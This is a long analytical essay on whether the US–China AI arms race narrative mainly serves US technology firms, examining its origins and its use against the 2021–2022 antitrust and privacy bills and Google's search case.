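# Does the US–China AI arms race narrative serve the technology industry?

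## The charge and how it can be tested

The US–China AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing over artificial intelligence, that one of them will win, and that the loser will suffer grave harm. American officials, executives and legislators of both parties have repeated it since about 2017 in arguments over antitrust law, privacy, safety rules for AI developers, military budgets and the sale of computer chips. Critics charge that technology firms promote the narrative because it brings them lighter rules and public money. The best known is the AI Now Institute, a research organisation founded at New York University that studies the power of technology companies. Other analysts answer that these critics ignore or play down China's actual spending on military AI. Both camps may be partly right, since a company can exaggerate a real danger, and much depends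 on which race each has in mind.

### Where the narrative came from

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes the main passages. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to be the world's "primary" leader in the technology by 2030, with a domestic industry worth $150 billion. It also named the country's lack of high-end chips as a weakness. The language of competition was therefore in an official Chinese document from the start, and American lobbyists did not have to invent it. But the targets were for China's standing and the size of its industry, and did not describe a contest with a single endpoint.

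The American reaction was quick and partly paid for. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, placed a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", as the journalist Yi-Ling Liu recounts in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The government followed early in 2019, when the White House released the American AI Initiative and the Pentagon released an AI strategy. *Killer Apps* (2019), a commentary from another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), listed both and then called the emerging arms race narrative a mistaken view of the risks. Eight months later, a CNAS report (CNAS, 2019) urged the country to respond to China as it had responded in the space race.

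Technology executives were involved in this debate from early on. A veteran of national security policy wrote *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* for The National Interest to sound an alarm, after a year of work with "a prominent leader in the technology industry". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its final report, in 2021, warned that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade if it did not act. But politicians had taken up the theme too. Pascal and Hwang (2019) quote the presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who told a Democratic primary debate that the country was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now".

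### Three races under one name

People who speak of "the AI race" mean at least three things by it.

In the military version of the AI arms race, the winner is the country that gets AI into its weapons and command systems fastest. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that whichever country most rapidly and effectively integrates new technology into war-fighting wins.

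Another is a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Its logic, as Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, sums it up in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, is that whoever gets to something like AGI wins. The argument assumes that AGI is near, that it will arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it can use it to secure a lead nobody can later close. If all of that holds, a few months matter enormously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Officials around President Biden seem to have thought in similar terms. *The three main doctrines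 on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that in private they tied every move to keeping China from getting there first.

The remaining version is about diffusion, the spread of AI through an economy or to other countries. The prize is market share. David Sacks, President Trump's first White House AI adviser, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic version of the contest to a race to secure oil rather than a race to build nuclear weapons.

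The differences matter because the versions support different, sometimes opposite, policies. Export controls, government limits on selling certain goods abroad, are the clearest case. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), American policy had begun with restrictions on particular firms and grew to cover chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support. People in Washington on both sides of this issue say they want to beat China, but those who believe in a race to AGI have a strong reason to keep the limits tight, while those who believe in a race for markets have a reason to sell.

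The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 combined several of these ideas. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, objects in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the plan treated AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single winner. He argues that the two countries are on different paths. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) is less doubtful that there is a race and counts two, both barely controlled, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. The critics tend to accept that the companies are racing but dispute that the superpowers are.

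### Who makes the charge

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now and a former Google employee, made an early version of the charge. In remarks that the AI Now Institute reproduces, she called talk of China "a really convenient narrative" because it implies that regulation, or a pause to think about ethics, gets in the way of winning. AI Now's 2019 annual report identified the technology industry and the American defence establishment as the loudest voices behind the arms race idea. AI Now never claimed that companies were promoting the idea alone.

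By 2023 the accusation had become more specific. The AI Now Institute wrote that industry and national security figures were using the race to resist regulation of the largest American technology companies. The areas it named were antitrust, data privacy, and industrial policy (government use of subsidies, purchases, land or trade rules to build up a chosen industry). It also argued that institutions now backed what had been a sporadic talking point. When the national security commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and the commission's director continued to pursue its stated goals through the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body.

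Two years later the emphasis had moved from rules to money. The AI Now Institute (2025) called the race "a critical asset for US AI firms". It said the race turns governments into the firms' patrons, makes calls for accountability look like harm to the national interest, and makes the firms too strategically important to fail. The institute called this "AI arms race 2.0", traced it to the Biden administration, and said Trump had escalated it. It conceded that the arrangement no longer suits every company, since chip controls cut firms such as Nvidia off from a large market.

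Writers on foreign policy have made a similar case. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* says that the race argument has been "weaponized by the tech industry as a shield against regulation". It appeared in *Responsible Statecraft*, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. The article also says that the people involved often want both profit and American military strength, and that the two motives are hard to separate. Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, has made the argument about defence money in his work on Silicon Valley's ties to the Pentagon. A more sweeping version comes from the left of the climate movement. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* describes the race as a national priority that supports the industry's business, and as part of what it calls a corporate takeover of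 state capacity.

The fullest attempt so far to document the charge is *When the Chips are Down*, a working paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, dated 28 April 2026. Liu based much of her Transformer article on it. By her account, *When the Chips are Down* traces the race narrative from 2017 into 2026 and examines what policies technology companies attached to it. The article's material includes newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony and submissions to government, along with the contracts, donations and careers that tie companies to officials.

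Their main finding is that the industry used the narrative to advance a wide agenda, including export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Liu describes two clusters of influence, one around Biden and one around Trump. She places Schmidt, the research organisations CSET and RAND, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the AI company Anthropic in the first. Most of these were worried about AGI and inclined to hold China back. The second consists of people with ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, to Scale AI and to the investor Peter Thiel, who mostly want fewer rules and more exports. The race narrative served both clusters, even though they wanted different things.

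Liu grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Anthropic is an exception to the claim that firms talk about China to escape restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the China argument to call for tighter export controls, while a trade council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft pushed back against them. But Anthropic still fits the claim that firms promote the race, and limiting its Chinese competitors' access to chips is hardly against its interest.

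Liu also discloses that Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is *Transformer*'s primary funder. The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of people. Hashim, who edits *Transformer*, is also the journalist *Responsible Statecraft* interviewed about why lobbyists talk about China. In discussing the narrative's origins, Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) rely largely on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Several citations can therefore contain fewer independent findings than their number suggests, though this doesn't make the work wrong.

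### Four claims that need different evidence

The charge combines four claims: that firms with a stake in the race narrative promote it, that they gain from it, that it changes decisions, and that it misrepresents China. Critics often prove one of these claims and write as if they had proved all four.

Promotion is the easiest to establish, because it happens in public. After Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that America must win the AI war. It is harder to establish how much the firms' promotion adds, because many others promote the same narrative. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies are doing necessary work for the country's values and interests. It finds this theme in the testimony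 of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and related language among the senators. That pattern could mean that executives persuaded legislators, or that they told legislators what they already liked to hear. By May 2025, politicians in both parties were using the language of competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both saying at the same hearing that America should beat China.

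Showing that the industry gained requires evidence from contracts, budgets and rules that never took effect. That evidence should exclude profits from policies the government would have adopted anyway. Losses should also be deducted, because the same narrative that helps one firm win a defence contract may lead another to lose its Chinese customers. It makes sense to speak of the industry's interest when several firms want the same benefit, such as preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, but it mostly does not for chip exports.

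The claim about decisions is the hardest to test, and the political importance of the charge depends on it. Testing it requires some idea of what would have happened without the China argument. People in Washington do believe that the argument works. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China. Hashim reasoned that lobbyists keep talking about China "because it works".

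This is suggestive, but lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail. In an example from Liu's own article, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace, according to *The New Yorker*. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Better evidence would be a legislator who switched sides and gave China as the reason, or a bill that died although it faced no other obstacle, but there usually were other obstacles. Responsible Statecraft itself says that opponents of California's 2024 AI safety bill widely used ordinary economic arguments about innovation, and that national security counted for more in Congress than in the states.

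Whether the narrative misdescribes China has to be tested with evidence about China, not American lobbying records. *China in Global Tech Discourse*, by Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak for AI Now, raised the issue by criticizing the usual accounts for portraying the country as a monolith. More concrete evidence has since appeared. China's AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, covers the use of AI across industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. A serious state race to AGI would require pooling the country's computing power in one national effort, which Beijing has not done. Funding is also rough evidence against such a race. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

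This is a good case against one version of the race, though several heads of Chinese AI companies say they are pursuing AGI, and Rendall and colleagues qualify their own claim by saying that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". But the AI+ Initiative supports the diffusion version, since it is a plan to spread AI through an economy as fast as possible. It has little bearing on the military version. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks, covers both the justifications for the narrative and the many ways to challenge it. A reader weighing them has to check each time which race the writer is discussing.

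### Motive, truth and threat inflation

A speaker's interest in a statement is a reason to check it, but does not make it false. Wang, whose company sold AI services to the Pentagon, told Congress that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Whether he was right depends only on how much the two countries were spending.

Profit also does not show that a speaker is insincere. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that the survival of the free world was at stake in the race to AGI and that America needed a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund of the same name, which by Liu's account came to manage over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He could equally be cashing in on fear or betting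 on what he believes, and the bet is some evidence of belief. But the fund's bet depends on the build-out and can make money whether or not China is racing, so its success would be very little evidence for that part of the essay.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the evidence supports. We can test for it by comparing what someone said with the evidence available at the time. The test does not depend on intent, though motive helps to explain why inflation happens and suggests where to look for it. Rendall and colleagues think that some promoters of the AI race probably believe their own story, while others may be exaggerating deliberately. They see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies overstated foreign threats. The comparison fits AI companies rather well, since they know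 more than most officials about what their systems can do. It fits less well for claims about the Chinese military, about which a software executive has no obvious inside knowledge.

The counter-critique begins with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA is preparing for what it calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI runs through command, sensing and weapons. China also has a policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military work, known as military-civil fusion. The PLA is putting real money and effort into AI, as its purchasing records can help to show, and the counter-critique is that critics of the arms race narrative ignore this or play it down. A critic who explains American alarm by American profits alone therefore leaves out part of its cause.

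Some of the people who doubt the race narrative have accepted much of this for years. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric but also said that it reflected real shifts in strategy, including China's announced ambitions. ÓhÉigeartaigh later co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*. Pascal and Hwang thought that Yang and the national security commission were right about China's strengths, but that "arms race" was still the wrong frame because a mix of competition and cooperation would serve the United States better. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that both countries spend billions a year on AI, including on more autonomous weapons, but that the rhetoric often outpaces the technology. These positions are consistent, because a government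 can leave AGI out of its economic plans and still buy software that picks out targets for its missiles.

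## The antitrust and privacy bills in Congress, 2018 to 2022

In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a research firm that had worked for the Trump campaign and had harvested data on 87 million Facebook users. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes, which included an answer in case a senator asked about breaking up the company: "U.S. tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." Bloomberg Law published the text that night in *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018).

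Zuckerberg never used his prepared line about a break-up. Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook was a monopoly, Zuckerberg replied that it didn't feel like one to him, and Graham did not press him about a break-up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg's Own Data Disclosed After Senate Hearing*. The notes are still unusually good evidence of what Facebook expected to work on senators, because they weren't written for the public, but they can't show that it would have worked. Transformer puts this hearing at the start of the industry's use of the race narrative against regulation, but the line doesn't mention AI. At that stage the worry was about Chinese internet companies in general.

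The warning seemed at odds with Facebook's own conduct. Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* recalls that Zuckerberg had met President Xi Jinping and lectured in Mandarin, and that Facebook had reportedly developed censorship software in the hope of entering the Chinese market. Facebook could, however, have wanted Chinese customers while fearing Chinese competitors.

In May 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said that people were concerned about the power of American technology companies, but were also concerned about Chinese ones and realised that nobody was going to break those up. The AI Now Institute quotes this as a warning from Facebook. The Hill's *Sandberg says breaking up Facebook wouldn't fix its problems* has a longer version of the quotation, in which she says she heard this from members of both parties in private meetings in Washington. If so, some members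 of Congress already held this view, though Sandberg had an incentive to pass on the conversations that suited her employer. Eric Schmidt, by then a former Google chairman, said much the same to a British newspaper a few days later. *The Corner Newsletter, May 30, 2019* (2019), from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called the argument a talking point that the big platforms were increasingly using.

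### Four House bills and the security case against them

The bills that Facebook had feared came three years after the hearing. A House subcommittee investigated Facebook, Google, Amazon and Apple for 16 months and in October 2020 published a 450-page report recommending new laws. In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved four bills aimed at these companies. Sykes (2021) explains in *The Big Tech Antitrust Bills*, an analysis for Congress's research service, that the main bill would have covered only platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, or 100,000 business users. The platform's owner also needed annual sales or a market value above $600 billion, and the platform had to be a "critical trading partner" for other businesses. The drafters reportedly believed that only the four companies met all these conditions.

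In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group to which all four belonged, responded with a white paper it had commissioned from the law firm King & Spalding. CCIA's *National Security Issues Posed by House Antitrust Bills* opens with the "innovation race with China" and finds a danger to national security in each of the bills.

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the platforms from favouring their own products, as when Google places its own travel or map service above a competitor's. It listed 13 kinds of forbidden conduct. Under existing law, a plaintiff in a monopolization case has to prove that the defendant has monopoly power, which can take years. The bill would have removed that requirement for the largest platforms. CCIA objected mainly to a provision that would have given other businesses access to the platforms'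 software and hardware features. It feared that companies beholden to foreign adversaries might use the provision to demand source code or data about American users. It also feared that a platform could no longer act against a Chinese competitor that spread disinformation, because the competitor would complain of discrimination.

This argument had some merit. According to Sykes, the bill excused conduct necessary to prevent a violation of law or protect users' privacy, but the company had to prove that the conduct was necessary by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard. A security team that wanted to cut off a suspicious Chinese app would have had to consider whether its reasons would hold up in court. Congress could have fixed this by changing the text, and the problem did not justify letting platforms rank their own shopping results first.

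The ACCESS Act would have required the platforms to connect with competing services and to let users take their data elsewhere, so that people would not have to stay on a social network just because their friends were there. CCIA again warned that foreign companies would be among the services connecting. Sykes lists security and privacy among the usual objections to such rules. Those objections apply to a careless American start-up as well as to a Chinese company.

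CCIA had a weaker argument against the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, which would have barred the four companies from buying actual or potential competitors. CCIA argued that without the largest American bidders, Chinese companies could buy promising American firms more cheaply. But the government can already block foreign purchases on security grounds, and Quartz mentions that it had recently stopped Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from taking over the American chip designer Qualcomm.

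The Ending Platform Monopolies Act went furthest. It would have forbidden a platform's owner to run other businesses that gave it a conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, could not have both operated its marketplace and sold its own brands there. CCIA repeated the point about foreign buyers and added a better argument, that a company with many products sees attacks on all of them and can warn the intelligence agencies, while smaller companies would each see less. The strength of that argument depends on how small the resulting companies would be. Amazon would still be enormous without its own brands, but Google might well see fewer attacks if it had to give up several of its main services.

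CCIA described the competition carelessly. It wrote that nine of the world's twenty most valuable technology companies were Chinese "as of 2018", three years earlier, and then a few pages later that China "now has" nine of the top twenty. It also said that foreign rivals were "entirely exempt" from the bills. They were exempt in practice, but the thresholds Sykes describes were based on size and American users, so a Chinese platform that grew large enough in the United States would have met them too.

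### The twelve former officials

On 15 September 2021, within days of the white paper, twelve former intelligence and defence officials, including former director of national intelligence John Negroponte, wrote to House leaders. Axios reported the letter in *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021). The officials argued that breaking up American companies while leaving Huawei, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba alone could impede the innovation that keeps America ahead. They praised a $200 billion research and competition package that the Senate had passed in June with China in mind, and asked Congress to study the security implications of the antitrust bills before going further.

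CCIA promoted the letter on its website the same day, in Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021). Dan Coats, another former director of national intelligence, was one of the twelve signatories. He had also helped write the white paper, since he now worked at King & Spalding. Competition Policy International's *New study says antitrust bills put US security at risk* quotes an interview in which he called the debate about economics and innovation legitimate but urged people to "also take a look at the national security". When he signed the letter in September as a former public servant, he was endorsing an argument that his firm had just prepared for the companies' trade association.

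Axios immediately noted that several signatories had joined the boards of organisations with funding from technology companies. Politico then looked into all twelve and, according to the AI Now Institute's summary, tied each of them to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. This is a serious finding about disclosure, but the ties vary considerably in strength. Sitting on the board of a think tank that has Google among its donors is a weaker tie than being paid to sign a letter. People who have spent their careers on foreign threats may also sincerely believe that large American companies are useful against them. Their experience gave them some authority on espionage and cyberattacks, but much less on whether Amazon's treatment of its merchants helps or harms innovation.

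In October, other groups answered in a letter to the same House leaders, organised by the American Economic Liberties Project (2021), which campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement. They pointed to the officials' "financial and other direct ties to Big Tech" and argued that sheltering the companies from antitrust law would turn them into state-backed national champions. The twelve officials had themselves named the creation of national champions as one of Beijing's methods.

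A second group of security veterans, some of whom had written before, sent a letter in April 2022. The industry group TechNet publicized it as *Former Cabinet Secretaries, CIA Directors, Military Leaders and Other National Security Officials*. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and the emphasis had moved from China to cyberattacks. One signatory, the former homeland security secretary Jeh Johnson, disclosed that his law firm had technology clients with an interest in the legislation. The signatories made a more specific request than the first group had, asking both chambers to send the bills to their committees on the armed services, intelligence and homeland security.

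That request suggests how the security argument could have helped the companies without changing anyone's mind. Bills that have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress have to start again. Review by three more committees in each chamber would probably have used up the remaining time, and a member who disliked the bills could have supported the referral without defending Google or Facebook.

### Why the antitrust bills died

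None of the four bills reached a vote on the House floor. Their support had been thin from the start. The committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act by 24 votes to 20, with Democrats and Republicans on both sides, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026). The Democrats had a narrow majority in the full House, so a few defectors could defeat the bill. The committee vote came almost three months before the white paper and the letter, although the bills' opponents on the committee had already used similar security arguments in June.

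AppleInsider's *Group rebuts claims Big Tech antitrust efforts would weaken national security* explained that by October 2021 the bills were waiting behind disputes over the federal budget and had no agreed route to the floor. FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *American Innovation and Choice Online Act*, shows that the committee did not formally report the bill to the House until 21 December 2022, eighteen months after approving it and about two weeks before the Congress ended.

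Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the House found time for milder antitrust measures. The committee had approved two others in June 2021, one on merger filing fees and one on where state attorneys general can bring their cases. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Policy Briefing* notes that these had wider support in both parties. The House passed them in September 2022, and they became law in December. The same law requires merging companies to tell the government about subsidies from China and other foreign adversaries. Members could therefore worry about China and still vote for antitrust legislation, and that worry may even have helped this law pass.

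The American Innovation and Choice Online Act did better in the Senate, where the Judiciary Committee approved its own version in January 2022, four months after the officials' letter. Members of both parties voted for it, including Ted Cruz, who had some reservations. Six Republicans opposed it. The clear majority in favor suggests that the China argument was less powerful than its users hoped. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, then never brought the bill to the floor.

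Senators also argued about whether the ban on discrimination would let people sue a platform for taking down their posts. Several Democrats feared it would. CSIS's *Breaking Down the Arguments for and against U.S. Antitrust Legislation* reports that the Senate version tried to prevent this by forbidding only uneven treatment that could "materially harm competition". But some prominent Republicans wanted antitrust enforcement to stop what they regarded as the censorship of conservatives, so the limit that reassured Democrats disappointed them. The companies also campaigned hard against the bill, claiming it would ruin products people liked.

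Judging by the order of events, the China argument therefore explains little of this failure. It didn't cause the narrow vote in the House committee or prevent the comfortable one in the Senate committee. It may have mattered in the following months, when Schumer had to judge whether he could find the sixty votes a contested bill usually needs in the Senate. Senators with doubts could then cite letters from former CIA directors, but none of these senators seems to have turned against the bill and named China as the reason.

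It did affect the bill's text. Chuck Grassley, Amy Klobuchar and four other senators reintroduced the bill in June 2026, and a Senate Judiciary Committee fact sheet, *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act (AICOA)*, answers much of the CCIA paper. Platforms would not have to share data with companies controlled by a foreign adversary, and could defend conduct that protects their security. The fact sheet also says the bill gives officials no power to dictate how companies develop AI.

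The industry still opposed the bill. Don't Break What Works (2026), a CCIA campaign, led with free Google services, Amazon's two-day shipping and a comparison with European regulation. Other groups told Roll Call that the bill would damage American technology leadership, so the older argument was still in use. But the companies' objection evidently did not depend on the foreign access provisions, since it continued after those provisions were gone.

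### Facial recognition and the federal privacy bill

Zuckerberg used the China argument at the 2018 hearing when discussing privacy law. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which legal changes would help after Cambridge Analytica. Zuckerberg suggested clearer explanations of how companies use data and more control for users, then asked for room to innovate. Without it, he said, American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors" in areas such as facial recognition.

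AI Now presents this as a complaint about consent requirements. But in the official U.S. Senate record of the hearing, Zuckerberg proposed a balance "where you obtain special consent for sensitive features like face recognition" while companies stay free to innovate. A few minutes later he told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would introduce the facial recognition controls required by European law worldwide, whatever Congress decided. He was using China to argue against requirements beyond consent, which is a more modest position than the one his critics attribute to him.

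His example was still poor. China did have three billion-dollar companies that worked only on facial recognition, and the United States had none. But Quartz attributes this largely to the Chinese government, which backed the technology and used it for public surveillance. Letting Facebook tag people's photographs without asking them would not have closed that gap. In November 2021, Facebook announced that it was shutting down its facial recognition system.

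The same argument was made in 2022 against the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, the most serious attempt in years at a general federal privacy law. The bill would have limited the data companies could collect and given people rights to see, correct and delete it. In September, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, argued that the bill could make American companies less competitive while the country was "in a global race with China to lead the world in AI". This time the argument centred on AI. AI systems learn from data, so restricting data collection can appear to restrict AI development.

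By then the bill was already in trouble for a different reason. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, including California's, which Californian officials considered stronger in important respects. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had approved the bill in July by 53 votes to 2, with both votes against coming from California Democrats. On 1 September Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, who was from San Francisco, said the bill did not guarantee Californians the protection they already had. She never scheduled a vote. Cantwell, who chaired the responsible Senate committee, thought the enforcement provisions were too weak and did not take the bill up either.

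Pelosi and Cantwell had the power to stop the bill, and both objected that it protected consumers too little. The Chamber thought it restrained business too much, and wanted a federal law that replaced state laws more completely and gave individuals no right to sue. Its opposition may have made a compromise harder, since every concession to California would have lost some business support. But the China argument didn't persuade Pelosi or Cantwell, and the dispute over preempting state laws explains the bill's failure much better. From 2024, companies cited China to argue for preemption in the fights over state AI safety laws.

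### How far China regulates its companies

The companies and their allies repeatedly claimed that China leaves its own technology firms alone. CCIA wrote that foreign firms were "fully exempt from any comparable regulatory oversight". This was roughly true of the American bills but badly out of date about how Chinese firms were regulated in China.

In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platforms. In July it blocked a merger between two video game streaming sites in which Tencent was the main investor, and ordered Tencent to give up its exclusive rights to music. The House bills addressed the same kind of conduct, and Beijing acted months before CCIA and the twelve officials wrote. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, replied to the officials that China regulated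 its platforms too. News Media Alliance's *Intelligence Officials Express Concern Over Big Tech Breakup* reported his reply with approval. The alliance represents newspaper publishers, who were in their own dispute with Google and Facebook over advertising money, but Beijing's actions were public, and anyone writing about Chinese technology companies in September 2021 should have known of them.

Sandberg's narrower statement, that no one was going to break up the Chinese companies, holds up better, since the regulator did not break up Alibaba or Tencent. Promoting competition was also probably not Beijing's main aim. AI Now cites scholars who think the government was reasserting control over private industry and pushing companies to follow its industrial plans. These cases show that the Chinese government was willing to impose large costs on its leading companies during the supposed race,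 but not that antitrust enforcement makes a country stronger.

The record on privacy is similar, except that China tightened its own rules during the period. In 2018 Zuckerberg could fairly say that Chinese competitors worked under a looser regime. The Chamber had much less justification for saying so in 2022, because China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law had both come into force in the autumn of 2021. The second requires a company to obtain separate consent before it handles sensitive information such as a person's face, which is close to what Zuckerberg had offered the senators.

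Some people made a cultural version of the claim, that Chinese people care less about privacy. The AI Now Institute quotes the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee saying that Chinese users are more willing to trade some privacy for security or convenience. But Lee also said that China enforces its laws against selling personal data quite strongly. The institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) adds that Chinese consumers and workers have protested against intrusive technology, and that facial recognition in housing compounds and public places has been hotly disputed.

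The difference is in how Chinese law treats the state. The Personal Information Protection Law formally applies to government bodies, but they don't need consent for what their legal duties require, and they don't have to notify people when doing so would impede those duties. A separate 2017 law obliges organisations to support the intelligence services. Chinese law thus limits what Alibaba may do with its customers' data much more than what the police may do with it. None of the analysts AI Now relies on claims that the rules are adequate or that officials always enforce them.

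A narrower version of the industry's claim is still true. A Chinese company that builds surveillance systems for the government can collect data on people's faces and movements on a scale that no American company could lawfully match. That gives it an advantage in surveillance technology, but it has little to do with whether an American shopping site should be able to keep its customers' data indefinitely, which is the kind of issue the privacy bill addressed.

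### Whether a country needs giant firms

The companies had a better argument than the one about Chinese regulation. Private companies in the United States pay for much of the research on which military and economic power now depends, and CCIA pointed out that the companies the bills targeted were among the world's largest corporate spenders on research. The government could not easily replace that money. CCIA also quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence on why size matters in AI. A company with more users gets more data, which produces better algorithms, which attract more users, until a few companies dominate. The commission warned that if those companies were Chinese, the United States would face a geopolitical challenge as well as a commercial loss.

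Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank partly funded by technology companies, has long made similar arguments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Antitrust Legislative Proposals* made this case in February 2022. It opened with a passage from the Biden White House about the world's powers "racing to develop and deploy" AI. The Chamber thus borrowed the race narrative from the administration whose antitrust policy it was fighting. It counted Europe as a competitor alongside China.

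Later events gave this argument some support. In 2017, Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and Google could afford to fund such research for years without an obvious product. OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-known younger companies, came to depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for money and computing power.

But a start-up turned Google's invention into ChatGPT, and Google had to catch up. The other side would predict roughly this, since a company with a very profitable search business has reason to be slow with a product that might replace it. CCIA had also quoted the commission selectively. As the AI Now Institute points out, the commission wrote in its final report that the concentration of the AI industry in a few companies threatened American competitiveness. The commission worried that these companies drew talent away from start-ups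 and government, and that the cost of computing left new companies with "narrowing paths to growth".

President Biden's July 2021 executive order on competition went further than the commission, stating that the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization" but more competition and innovation from firms of every size. In January 2022 an interviewer asked Lina Khan, whom Biden had made chair of the Federal Trade Commission, about Beijing's treatment of its technology companies. She replied that governments in many places had recognised that if monopoly power grows without limit "its power can rival that of the state". That is a political reason why a government might want to restrain such companies, but it leaves open whether doing so speeds up research. Lucas Kunce of the American Economic Liberties Project made the more practical point that consolidation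 leaves the military with fewer suppliers.

The administration was also divided. Progressives attacked Biden's commerce secretary in December 2021 for defending American technology companies, according to a footnote in ITIF (2022). ITIF wrote its letter in response to the American Economic Liberties Project. It answered the charge that the big platforms flatter Beijing by saying that every American company that wants to do business in China has to do so. That is probably true, but it does little to support the claim that the platforms are a defense against China.

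The argument about research budgets is strongest against breaking companies up, because a forced sale could separate a laboratory from the business that funds it. It is weak against rules on conduct, since a Google that has to rank a competitor's maps fairly loses some revenue but keeps its laboratories, data and computing power. Most of the paper and the letters treated the four bills as one attack on American technology, so objections to the most drastic bill also counted against the mildest.

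### Google's search case

Google made the argument again in 2025, this time about a court case rather than legislation. Judge Amit Mehta had ruled in August 2024 that the company illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, largely by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default. The Justice Department asked him to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser and to make Google share search data with competitors. When the remedies hearings opened in April 2025, Google said publicly that the proposals would hold back American innovation while the country was in a fierce race with China for technological leadership.

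Mehta issued his decision in September 2025. He let Google keep Chrome, prohibited exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data. The result was much closer to what Google wanted than to what the government had asked for, but he did not give China as the reason. He found that the government had overreached in seeking the sale of Chrome, which Google had not used to impose its illegal restraints. He also thought that competition from AI chatbots had begun to threaten Google's position, which made him cautious about drastic measures. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later another federal judge refused to break up Google's advertising technology business.

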